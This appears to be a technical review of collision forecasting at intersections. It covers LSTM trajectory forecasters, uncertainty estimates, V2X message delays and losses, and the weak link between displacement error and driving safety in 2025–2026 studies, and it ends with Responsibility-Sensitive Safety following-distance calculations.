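The forecaster is an encoder-decoder built from LSTM networks. The encoder compresses the 30 past readings into a memory state. The decoder uses that state to forecast the position 0.1 seconds ahead, then uses this forecast to produce the next one, and so on up to three seconds. At three seconds, the average error was 1.13 m in simulated Luxembourg traffic and 0.75 m in Monaco, compared with more than 7 m for a method that assumes constant speed.

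A second group of networks estimates how uncertain each forecast is. For each coordinate, one output is a lower limit that 10% of true positions should fall below, and the other is an upper limit that 90% should fall below. The training penalty for a limit with target share $q$ is

$$\rho_q(z)=\begin{cases} q\,z & z\ge 0\\ (q-1)\,z & z<0\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the true position minus the limit. With $q=0.9$, a limit that is 1 m too low costs 0.9 and one that is 1 m too high costs 0.1, so training pushes the limit up until about nine in ten true positions lie below it. The two limits should enclose 80% of positions. In the tests they enclosed 89% on average, so they were somewhat too wide, and unlike a conformal bound they come with no coverage guarantee. A wide range often means that the driver still has several options, such as turning or going straight on.

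The third step decides whether a pair of vehicles is in danger. It uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The trees receive both vehicles' forecast positions, their roads, the widths of the ranges and two measures of distance. The first is the plain distance between the forecast positions. The second is the expected squared distance, which includes the uncertainty:

$$E[d^2]=\left\|\hat y_i-\hat y_k\right\|^2+\text{tr}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_k)$$

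The trace term adds up the variances of both vehicles' positions in both directions. If the forecasts are 8 m apart and each of the four standard deviations is 2 m, the result is 64 + 16 = 80 m², equivalent to a distance of 8.9 m. Uncertainty always increases the measured distance, so with a fixed threshold it could only prevent alarms. Any extra alarms have to come from the forest's trees, which can learn from past crashes that wide ranges at a particular spot mean a higher risk of collision. In two examples from Selvaraj and colleagues, the forecast positions of the front bumpers were always at least 8 m apart, and the forest still correctly raised an alarm.

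The forest also learns to flag near misses. In the training data, a pair of vehicles counts as dangerous if it collided within three seconds or if its forecast distance fell below 4.87 m in Luxembourg or 3.51 m in Monaco. To limit false alarms, the manager sends a warning only after the forest has flagged the same pair three times in a row, which takes 300 ms. Both vehicles then brake to a stop.

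### Results with and without the uncertainty estimate

The traffic came from SUMO models of two real intersections without traffic control, one in each city. Each recording covered five morning hours and about 6,000 vehicles. Across the two recordings, the simulated drivers caused 441 collisions, about one every 80 seconds. The test data, about a fifth of the total, contained 90 of these collisions.

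| Alarm method | Luxembourg: crashes detected | Luxembourg: false alarms | Monaco: crashes detected | Monaco: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with uncertainty | 39 of 39 | 30 | 51 of 51 | 34 |
| Distance between forecasts only | 39 of 39 | 18 | 49 of 51 | 24 |
| Older system without a learned forecast | 38 of 39 | 186 | 49 of 51 | 419 |

The learned forecast brought by far the largest improvement. Adding uncertainty caught two more crashes but raised 22 more false alarms, although the researchers argue that it should reduce false alarms. Its clearest benefit was earlier warnings. The median warning came 61% earlier than with distance alone, and in Luxembourg every warning came at least 2 s before the crash, compared with as little as 1.2 s under the distance rule.

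It is unclear how much of this is due to the uncertainty estimate, because the distance rule also has no random forest and sends its alarm at the first detection. A random forest without the uncertainty inputs would have been a fairer comparison.

Some of the warning times are also overstated. The forecasts cover only the next three seconds, yet one alarm came 8.8 s before the crash and another at least 20 s before. In the second case, two queuing cars set off, braked in time and then collided when they started again. The researchers counted the first alarm in that case as an early warning of the later crash.

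The false alarms look few because the simulated crashes are frequent. Thirty false alarms in a fifth of five hours is about 30 an hour. At a real crossroads with one crash a month, that rate for five busy hours a day would mean about 4,500 false alarms per crash. The number should be lower in real traffic, which should have fewer near misses than this simulation. Some of the false alarms were also justified, since one driver had braked to avoid the other in three of the four Luxembourg cases where the cars stayed at least 15 m apart. Even so, drivers would probably learn to ignore such a system.

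### What "all dangers averted" rests on

Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that their system averted all the simulated dangers. They took the recorded paths of the pairs of vehicles that collided, calculated what would have happened if both had braked after the alarm, and repeated the calculation 20 times with random delays. The delays were 2.4 to 18 ms for the radio, 23 ms for the server and 400 ms for the car to process the alarm. They added 0.5 to 0.9 s of reaction time for human drivers and none for automated cars.

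This adds up to about 0.43 s before an automated car brakes and 1.11 s before a human driver does. The next table shows how much warning a car travelling at a steady 14 m/s (50 km/h) needs to stop just short of the other car's path.

| Who brakes | Braking | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 9 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| Automated car | 4.5 m/s² | 2.0 s |
| Human driver | 9 m/s² | 1.9 s |
| Human driver | 4.5 m/s² | 2.7 s |

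The claim holds fully for automated cars that brake at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit on dry asphalt. With human drivers, one side collision remained at each intersection. In Luxembourg it happened only with the gentler braking, and the alarm cut the faster car's impact speed from 12.1 to 5.6 m/s. In Monaco it happened at both braking rates, and even the harder braking reduced the faster car's speed only from 12.2 to 11.5 m/s. Both dangerous situations arose when a driver suddenly braked hard, leaving little time for any forecast.

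The assumed human reaction time is also short. With the median daytime response of 1.38 s that Behera and colleagues cite, a human driver braking at 9 m/s² would need about 2.6 s of warning. With only 90 crashes in the sample, avoiding all of them is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%.

The calculation left the rest of the traffic unchanged, so no car behind had to react to the sudden stop. It also left out the effects of braking after false alarms. The input was ideal, since every vehicle sent messages with correct positions.

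### What delay costs

A car at 14 m/s moves 25 cm during the longest radio delay in that study, and 2.8 m during a delay of 200 ms. If the car would have stopped exactly at the edge of the other car's path by braking at 9 m/s², the 200 ms delay means it reaches that edge at $\sqrt{2\times 9\times 2.8}\approx 7.1$ m/s (26 km/h).

Delay does less harm to the forecast, provided that each message includes the time the car sent it. The server can then advance the car's position along its course before forecasting. If the car began to brake at 7 m/s² just after sending, a 200 ms delay leaves an error of ½ × 7 × 0.2² = 0.14 m. After a second without a message, the error is 3.5 m, about the same as the danger threshold in Monaco.

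Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, measured each delay in a field trial with a lidar and a server beside a crossing on a university campus in Japan. Within 25 m of the crossing, the server steered and braked a small electric car over Wi-Fi, using a learned driving policy. It also controlled a simulated second car. Sensing took 28.8 ms, the radio 8.5 ms, the decision 42 ms and the car's physical response 100 ms. The total was about 180 ms, during which a car moving at 14 m/s travels 2.5 m. The radio accounted for only a twentieth of the delay.

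The car stopped 8.5 m from pedestrians on average, compared with 3.2 m when it did its own planning. It received the roadside detections in both cases, so the difference comes from which system made the decision and is little evidence of the radio data's value. The trial had no collisions. The delays exclude the time needed to set up the Wi-Fi connection.

Delays are much longer when cars share what their sensors detect, because the messages are larger. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios at intersections, motorway ramps and car parks. The design that sent the least data took 298 ms to send an update of about 60 kB to one partner. The design that sent the most took 107 seconds to exchange 30 MB among all four units. With an unlimited network, this high-data design scored 0.81 on a detection measure from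 0 to 1, but with the real radios it scored 0.32, slightly below a single car working alone. The low-data design's score fell only from 0.81 to 0.75 when all four units shared data, although the data were 0.9 s old.

*Fresh, Not Full* (2026) tested the economical design on the same recordings with a stricter measure of detection accuracy. A delay of one frame (0.1 s) caused about half as much loss as a delay of eight frames. These are errors in detecting cars, but a forecast that starts from the wrong position will usually be wrong too.

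Cars can avoid much of this load by exchanging finished forecasts. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2026), each car broadcasts its forecasts for the vehicles around it in messages of at most 1,500 bytes, about a fortieth of the size above. The receiver adjusts them to its own clock and combines them with its own forecasts. A three-second forecast that arrives 0.1 s late still covers the next 2.9 s, so short delays should do little harm. On real recordings from two cars, the method modestly raised the share of forecasts that ended within 0.5 m of the true position, by 1.69% for one car and 1.22% for the other.

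### Lost and wrong messages

*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated crossings with a blocked view and found that braking triggered by radio messages avoided about 99% of crashes when the messages were perfect. It left position errors and unreliable radio to later work. The learned vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) system in *Intersection collision prediction and prevention* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) correctly recognised more than 80% of collisions, but the paper acknowledges that the effect of V2V reliability on prediction is not yet clear.

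Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, tested that effect in the CARLA simulator. They ran each scene with two copies of the ego vehicle, one using the received messages and the other the true state of the traffic. They attributed a failure to the radio only if the first copy failed and the second stayed safe. Cars often act on wrong information without harm. Of the 112 scenes, 60 included at least one decision based on wrong information about the traffic, but only one led to a failure caused by the radio.

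The researchers then wrote 50 scenes with deliberate faults, and the software failed only 7 of them at first. Most late or missing messages did no harm, because the software detected when its data were too old (over 0.5 s for warnings about crossing traffic, 0.3 s for warnings about the car ahead) and fell back on a cautious response. An automated search then adjusted the timing, speeds and size of the faults, and a language model rewrote some of the scenes. After these changes, the software failed 32 of the 50. This result is less certain than the first, because much of the search ran on a simplified simulator.

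Messages that were recent but wrong did more damage, because nothing about them looked suspicious. In one scene, the traffic light's message stayed on green after the light had turned red. The car with the message drove through the red light, while its twin without the message stopped. Position errors can be just as hard to notice. The *LAST-V2X* software allows for an error of 1.5 m when it warns about crossing traffic. If the reported positions of two cars are each off by that much in opposite directions, the cars can appear 3 m closer together or further apart than they are, which is most of the 3.51 m threshold in Monaco. Deliberately false messages could mislead a forecaster in the same way, so a car should check messages against its own sensor readings wherever it can.

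Buildings block radio signals as well as drivers' views, so warnings can be lost where they are most needed. In one simulated town, the share of road with reception rose from 47.7% to 95.8% when the researchers reduced the assumed signal loss from 5 decibels to 1 decibel per metre of building. Changing the transmitter's power tenfold in either direction shifted the share by less than four percentage points.

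### Cars that send nothing

A warning between two cars requires both to have a radio. If a share $p$ of cars has one and cars meet at random, both cars have one in a fraction $p^2$ of encounters. At 4%, the present share among new cars in China, that is about one encounter in 600.

The *LAST-V2X* tests included two cars on crossing paths. When both had radios, the later car yielded in all ten runs, and they never came closer than 12.7 m. When neither had a radio, their closest distance averaged 5.6 m, and they touched in two of the ten runs. Equipping only one car gave exactly the same result as equipping neither.

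Adoption also matters in a line of traffic. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated emergency braking on a motorway at 130 km/h. Halving the collisions required equipping 55% of cars with radio alone, 66% with on-board sensors alone, or 45% with both. Sensors did better than radio when few cars had either, because a car's sensors work even if the car ahead has no equipment. Radio, however, can report braking several cars ahead, which the car in front hides from view. The simulated drivers took 2.5 s to react without a warning and 0.75 s with one, so much of the benefit depends on these assumed reaction times. Preventing collisions at intersections may be harder. The researchers cite an earlier study in which collisions at an intersection fell by more than 20% only when every vehicle had a radio.

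Roadside cameras and lidar can detect cars that have no radio, and the server can then warn the cars that do. But *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026) points out that such systems cannot influence the unequipped car, so the equipped car must avoid the collision on its own.

*VAST* (2026) simulated a similar situation, in which an automated car approached a crossing with poor visibility and another vehicle ignored the signal. Giving the car information by radio cut the collision rate from 78% to 40%. Near misses rose from 7 to 28, as many crashes became close calls. In several of the remaining crashes, the car slowed for a distant vehicle that it knew about only by radio, and a nearer one then drove into its path from the side. The intersection manager's alarms could cause the same kind of crash, since they tell both cars to stop wherever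 they are. Selvaraj and colleagues could not have detected such crashes, because their calculation kept the other vehicles on their recorded paths.

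## Whether a small forecast error means a safe plan: tests of 2025 and 2026

The intersection manager's learned forecaster was several times more accurate than a constant-speed assumption, and that large an improvement almost certainly makes a car safer. The best forecasters on the public benchmarks now differ by far less. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that displacement errors vary by under 15 cm among the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and by 8 cm among the top 20 on Waymo Open. Several groups have tested whether displacement error still predicts safety when the differences are this small.

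The cars in these tests use cameras or recorded positions and receive no radio messages. The findings should also apply to connected cars, because displacement error is calculated the same way whatever data the forecaster uses.

### The same error along the lane and across it

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and another car, 40 m ahead, is travelling at 15 m/s, so the ego vehicle would reach it in four seconds. If the other car is in the ego vehicle's lane and the forecaster places it 1.7 m too far ahead, the ego vehicle has 38.3 m instead of 40 m to slow by 10 m/s. The braking it needs rises from 1.25 to 1.31 m/s², a difference no passenger would notice.

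In another example, the other car is in the next lane, and the forecaster predicts that it will stay in the middle of that lane. Four seconds later, it has moved 1.7 m towards the ego vehicle. With the same cars and lanes as in the lane-change examples, the side gap before the car moves is only 1.6 m, so the paths overlap by 10 cm and the cars touch as the ego vehicle draws level.

The final displacement error is 1.7 m in both cases, so neither forecast counts as a miss under Argoverse 2's 2 m limit. A sideways error of 1.5 m would have left 10 cm between the cars, and an error of 1.7 m in the other direction would have left 3.3 m. The distance to the car in front also matters. If that car is only 5 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, a 1.7 m error along the lane raises the braking needed from 2.5 to 3.8 m/s². An average over thousands of forecasts combines all these cases, most of which are harmless.

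### People judging planned paths

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, had people judge the danger directly. The "long tail" means rare, difficult situations. Their procedure, FluidTest, evaluates the path that a planner proposes for the ego vehicle in scenes from a Waymo collection of difficult driving. They removed scenes whose outcome was too uncertain to judge, scenes in which the human driver held a constant speed, and scenes where faulty camera data made it impossible to draw a path accurately on the image. That left 151 scenes, each a single critical moment from a longer drive.

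For each scene, an annotator can play back one second of video from the front and rear cameras and compare the human driver's path over the next five seconds with the planner's. The annotator judges whether the planner's path adds a threat that the human's path does not have, answering yes, no or not sure. A decision takes five to seven seconds on average. A planned path can lie metres away from the human's and still be judged to add no threat.

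Software then sorts the threats into 32 types, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian, heading for a parked car or drifting sideways for no reason. The types are based on California's driver handbook. One AI model proposes types, a second checks each against a decision graph, and a third reviews the result and passes unresolved cases to people. These models need training on human labels. Without it, one commercial model found only 8% of the threats.

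The resulting score is the no additional threat rate (NATR):

$$\text{NATR}=1-\frac{\text{scenes with at least one confirmed added threat}}{\text{all scenes}}$$

A path with three threats counts the same as a path with one. The score is also relative to the human driver, so it does not penalize a planner for copying the driver's risky move.

Sun and colleagues scored the planners Poutine, RAP and their own VMA. Poutine builds on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and they reimplemented it because its developers had released no code. RAP is a more conventional network. The collision column in the table gives the share of scenes with a threat in the collision group, which includes paths on course to hit something after the five seconds end. The last column gives the share with poor driving, such as crawling without cause, that breaks no specific traffic rule.

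| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 s | NATR | Collision threats | Low-quality driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 0.35 | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 0.47 | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 0.49 | 9% | 29% |

Poutine stayed closest to the human drivers but added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP's displacement error was 18 cm higher, but it had about half as many collision threats. Ranking the three planners by displacement error gives the reverse of ranking them by collision threats, although this would happen by chance one time in six. VMA and RAP differ by only about three scenes on NATR, which is too few to mean much. Poutine and RAP differ by about 21 scenes, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

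NATR is not a crash rate. About half of Poutine's threats are in the low-quality group, and Sun and colleagues told annotators to include possible future risks. Annotators also needed training to agree. The three project members agreed in 79% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71, while two outsiders were less consistent. Two of the project members had also been inconsistent until the guidance included more examples.

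### Within one planner and across planners

Sun and colleagues also sorted the scenes into ten groups by displacement error and counted the threats in each. Within one planner's output, groups with larger errors contained more threats. The average error over five seconds and the final error tracked threats better than the average error over three seconds, because many mistakes, such as ending up in the wrong lane for a turn, appear only late. The relationship was weaker across different planners.

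This is probably because each planner tends to err in its own way. If one waits too long at junctions and another creeps forward too early, the same two-metre error is more dangerous for the second planner and may be only a nuisance for the first. In one scene, the human driver stood still for the full five seconds while RAP's path edged into the intersection, where cars could cross. RAP still received 10 out of 10 there on Waymo's own score for this collection, which uses human ratings of sample paths. Even in the 10% of scenes with the highest ratings, 40% of the paths added a threat.

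One of the paper's arguments for NATR is weaker once chance overlap is taken into account. Sun and colleagues reason that a good measure should pick out the same hard scenes whichever planner is driving. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP added one, while the two planners' worst tenths of scenes by displacement error overlapped by only 56%. But Poutine added a threat in more than half of all scenes, so an overlap of more than half would be expected by chance, compared with 10% for two sets that each contain a tenth of the scenes. Relative to chance, displacement error finds common hard scenes better than NATR does.

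### What carries over to forecasts of other cars

Displacement error is a fairer measure of a forecast than of a plan. A planner that overtakes a parked van a second later than the human did has a displacement error, but it may have driven just as well. A forecast of another car is wrong if it differs from what that car did. The earlier points about direction and about comparing different designs still apply fully to forecasts.

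Applying FluidTest's question to a forecast would mean asking whether a plan based on the forecast adds a threat, compared with a plan based on what the other car really did. Bouzidi and colleagues came close to testing this. They connected several forecasters to two planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and included an "oracle" that gives the planner the other cars' true future paths. They chose scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed or merged with another road user's at nearly the same time, because most recorded driving involves no such conflict.

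More accurate forecasters did not always produce better driving. In some cases, a network with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving as good as or better than the full version's. Consistency between successive forecasts also mattered. Benchmarks use one forecast per scene, but a moving car receives a new one many times a second. If the forecast for a nearby car keeps switching between "cuts in" and "stays in lane", the planner brakes, releases and brakes again. With a steadier forecaster that has the same average error, the planner could respond once.

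### When the best of six is not the likeliest

Best-of-K scoring adds another problem because it counts only the path closest to the truth, even if the forecaster gave that path a low probability. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in, and two forecasters each give six paths. Forecaster C's likeliest path, with a probability of 0.75, keeps the neighbour in its lane and ends 3.5 m from the truth. Another of its paths is off by only 0.3 m but has a probability of 0.05. Forecaster D gives the cut-in a probability of 0.8, and its path is off by 0.9 m, the closest of its six. Best-of-K scoring ranks C above D, although C's likeliest path misses the cut-in.

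C has a much lower minFDE₆ than D, at 0.3 m against 0.9 m. But a planner that acts on the path rated most likely would drive into the vehicle cutting in with C and brake for it with D. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty for low confidence in the closest path, which puts D ahead with 0.94 against 1.20. However, the penalty can never exceed 1, so a small enough distance error can still outweigh it. If C's unlikely path had been exactly right, C would have scored 0.90 and ranked ahead of D.

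How much this matters depends on the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues used two. One considers only the most probable path of each vehicle, so it discards C's unlikely path, and it relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The other can use C's unlikely path because it prepares separate plans for different possible paths. It keeps those plans identical for the first moments so it can delay the decision until the neighbour's intention is clearer.

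Chen and colleagues, who forecast lane changes around crash sites, avoided the problem by averaging the error over 20 sampled paths. Averaging removes the advantage of a lucky guess, but it still doesn't measure the direction of the errors. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averaged the error over six planned paths on 290 unusual scenes. One version of their model, GroundAct, had a displacement error of 1.55 m over five seconds, slightly less than the 1.61 m of Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger model from NVIDIA. But 11.9% of GroundAct's paths ran into recorded traffic, compared with 8.9% of Alpamayo's.

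### From early warnings to closed-loop tests

Researchers have known about the mismatch for several years. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) ran forecasters inside a driving simulator to study the gap between accuracy and driving performance. It had to leave out two of them because they were too slow to run there, a problem that displacement error does not measure. In the same year, the planner that won the open-loop part of a public nuPlan competition drove poorly in closed loop. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about other cars, could match the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives.

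Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount these cases and add newer ones in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They compared the open-loop displacement errors of seven planners with their scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.43), but the seven pairs of numbers they list give −0.14. Without the planner that was worst on both measures, the correlation is +0.37, meaning that larger errors went with better driving. Seven planners are too few to prove that there is no relationship, but a strong one should have shown up.

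A different open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, agreed much better with closed-loop results. It rates a planned path on collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for avoiding collisions, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on that item.

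That result is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, because a closed-loop driving score mostly measures whether the planner reaches the end of the route. A collision with another vehicle only multiplies a route's score by 0.6. The planner with the best results on collisions, road edges and time-to-collision ranked only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, although the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison scores speed separately. Collision rates are a better measure of safety than these combined scores.

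*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares simulated drives that ended in a collision with drives that the same planner completed. The plans from the collision drives were closer to the human driver's path, at a median distance of 1.2 m, compared with 2.0 m for the completed drives. The difference may partly arise because a crash ends a drive before the car can move far from that path. The paper also describes a correction method that moved planned paths by only centimetres, and for one planner slightly further from the human route, yet the closed-loop scores of the two planners tested rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points.

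### Equal drift, unequal collisions

The clearest experiment on this question changed only the training and kept the network design fixed. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a network to forecast the ego vehicle's path over the next six seconds. The baseline learned only from recordings. The closed-loop version also carried out the first two seconds of its forecast in a simulator, forecast again from wherever the car ended up, and learned to return to the human driver's path.

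In the test, the car followed the most likely of five forecast paths for a set interval and then forecast again, until six seconds had passed. With a six-second interval, the car follows a single forecast to the end, as in an open-loop test. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements. Yadav and Meisen checked for collisions and measured the distance from the human path every half second. The table gives the percentage of collisions on nuScenes and at a busy intersection in Frankfurt that a drone had filmed.

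| Time between forecasts | nuScenes, baseline | nuScenes, closed-loop training | Frankfurt, baseline | Frankfurt, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

With a single forecast, the two versions perform almost equally. When the car forecasts again every second, the baseline collides five times as often as the other version in Frankfurt. A real car would update its forecast at least that often. The same pattern appears at three other intersections that were not in the training data.

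In the half-second measurements on nuScenes, the closed-loop version had fewer collisions at every half second of the drive for intervals below two seconds. Both versions were the same distance from the human path at every interval, so comparing them by displacement would have shown no difference, even though the closed-loop version had up to 27% fewer collisions.

The usual explanation for closed-loop failures is that small errors grow. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car that is slightly slow misses a green light, waits through the whole red phase and falls far behind. Growing errors cannot fully explain the difference between the two versions here, because both drifted equally far on average. Yadav and Meisen attribute the difference to small, well-placed corrections. This fits the example of the two 1.7 m errors, where the direction of the error decided the outcome.

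In the same study, Yadav and Meisen also compared two ways of choosing which of the five paths to train in the simulator. With a new forecast every two seconds, the method with the lower best-of-five displacement error (1.11 m against 1.28 m) had 24% more collisions. With a new forecast every half second, the same method had both lower error and fewer collisions.

In some studies, however, forecast errors and closed-loop driving results have improved together. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a family of forecasting models at Waymo on up to 447,000 hours of driving. Training loss, open-loop errors and closed-loop results all improved as the models and the data grew. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern in a single model. Its open-loop losses and simulated collisions both fell along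 smooth curves as the training data increased.

These results agree with FluidTest's finding that displacement error is more useful within one planner than across planners. An engineer who trains the same model on more data can reasonably expect a lower error to mean fewer collisions. Yadav and Meisen's experiment limits this expectation, since their two versions had the same design and differed only in how they were trained.

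### Traffic made dangerous on purpose

Ordinary recordings contain few situations in which a bad forecast leads to a crash, so some benchmarks create them. NeuroNCAP uses nuScenes recordings to set up collision courses with a stationary vehicle, an oncoming one or one from the side. It generates new camera images after every step, so the planner's input reflects the planner's earlier actions. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared planners on ordinary recordings and on NeuroNCAP.

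| Planner | Average displacement error | Collisions, open loop | Collisions, NeuroNCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 0.61% | 88.6% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.21% | 92.5% |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 0.08% | 93.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.08% | 51.9% |
| DiffusionDrive with PrismAD | 0.55 m | 0.04% | 44.1% |

The two planners with the lowest displacement errors also collided least, so the error is of some use here, but it doesn't show how much the planners differ in safety. SparseDrive's error is only 4 cm larger than DiffusionDrive's, and their open-loop collision rates are the same, yet in dangerous traffic SparseDrive crashed in nearly every run and DiffusionDrive in about half. UniAD's error is 12 cm larger than SparseDrive's, but UniAD collided no more often.

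Inserted dangers are only useful if real drivers might behave that way. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, try to make a recorded scene dangerous by changing the behaviour of a single vehicle. Their software first looks for the vehicle whose present behaviour is keeping the scene safe. For crossing paths, it scores each candidate by

$$s=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t+0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed and $\Delta t$ is the difference between the two arrival times at the crossing point. At a relative speed of 12 m/s, a car that would arrive 1.5 s after the ego vehicle scores 6, and one that would arrive 0.5 s after it scores 12. The software then steers the chosen car towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times. A learned traffic model moves all the other vehicles, which can respond.

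On 100 nuScenes scenes, 22.7% of the generated situations led to a collision 8 to 10 seconds ahead, against 12.3% for the strongest earlier generator of the same kind. The generated traffic also stayed closer to the recording, averaging 1.88 m away against 2.09 m. When Jing and colleagues picked the vehicle at random and kept everything else the same, the collision rate fell only from 11.0% to 10.0%, but the distance from the recording rose from 0.72 to 1.02 m because the software had to force an unsuitable car into odd manoeuvres.

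These percentages describe the generator and cannot be used to rank planners. For each scene, the software produced 16 versions and kept the most dangerous, so the 22.7% figure applies only to those selected versions and does not estimate how often such crashes happen. Waymo has used reconstructions of real crashes, which avoids the question of whether the danger is plausible but limits the supply of scenarios to crashes that have happened.

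### Simulated drivers are forecasters too

Closed-loop tests can also miss unsafe behavior. The simulated cars around the ego vehicle follow a model of human driving, often a learned forecaster trained on the same kind of recordings as the forecaster under test. If the recordings contain few emergency stops, the simulated lead vehicle will seldom make one, and a forecaster that cannot predict them will pass. Sun and colleagues see a related bias in existing benchmarks, in which other cars always seem to yield, so a planner can accelerate where it should give way without the simulator recording a collision.

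The older alternatives have different faults. According to Rahmani and colleagues, rule-based drivers reproduce overall traffic flow well but not the range of individual behaviour. Replayed cars behave like people but do not react to the ego vehicle.

Yadav and Meisen's training experiments suggest that the concern about learned drivers is justified. Training against learned drivers, which react, cut collisions in the first second of a drive by more than 23% compared with training against replayed ones. Replayed drivers gave better results in the last two seconds, especially with a new forecast every half second. Yadav and Meisen suspect that learned drivers drift or become passive after a few seconds, so the ego vehicle meets too little resistance. An even mix of the two worked best at most of the intervals tested.

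Tests of realism offer some support for simulation. The best-known public one, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, checks whether the speeds, gaps and collisions in real recordings would be typical of the simulated traffic. Such a test can reveal simulated drivers that are too timid or too uniform. It is much weaker evidence about how they respond to something that is not in any recording, such as an ego vehicle that brakes for a cut-in that never happens. Jing and colleagues measure realism as distance from the recorded paths, which is again displacement error and also ignores the direction of the error.

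However, the case against displacement error as a safety measure does not depend on learned simulated drivers. FluidTest involved no simulated traffic, and Bouzidi and colleagues and Yadav and Meisen all replayed recorded cars. The simulated drivers do affect the collision rates, which should not be taken as rates for real roads.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, with another car 20 m behind at the same speed, when a false forecast makes it brake at 4 m/s² for two seconds. A follower replayed from a recording keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle 3.5 seconds after the braking starts. A simulated follower that copies the braking instantly stays 20 m behind. A human driver who responds after 1.38 s and brakes equally hard ends up 9 m behind. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim about a planner with both a test on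 real recordings and a closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. In this example, the test on recordings would count a crash, while the closed-loop test would show no problem.

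## Safety margins set by rule: minimum distances and the UN lane-keeping regulation

Engineers can also set a safety margin without a learned forecast. They specify the worst behaviour the car must allow for, such as the hardest braking by the lead vehicle, and calculate the distance needed to avoid a collision. The margin therefore doesn't depend on a forecaster's accuracy. The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

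Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules because they thought test driving could not prove a self-driving car safe enough. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a car that averages one accident every N hours has about a 37% chance of driving N hours without one.

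### The minimum following distance

In the worst case that RSS allows for, the lead vehicle suddenly brakes hard. The ego vehicle needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and may be accelerating during that time. It then brakes less hard than the lead vehicle did. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]_+$$

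where $v_r$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_f$ is the lead vehicle's speed and $a$ is the ego vehicle's highest acceleration during the response time. The ego vehicle will brake at $b$ or harder, and the lead vehicle at no more than $B$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

For two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and $b$ of 4 m/s², the first term is 12.5 m, the distance the ego vehicle covers during the response time at its present speed. The second term adds 0.4 m for the acceleration. The ego vehicle is then travelling at 26.5 m/s, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed, 87.8 m. In total it needs 100.7 m to stop. The last term subtracts the lead vehicle's stopping distance, which depends on how hard it brakes.

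| Hardest braking by the lead vehicle | Its stopping distance | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 78.1 m | 22.5 m | 0.9 |
| 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | 38.2 m | 1.5 |
| 6 m/s² | 52.1 m | 48.6 m | 1.9 |
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 61.6 m | 2.5 |
| Stops on the spot | 0 m | 100.7 m | 4.0 |

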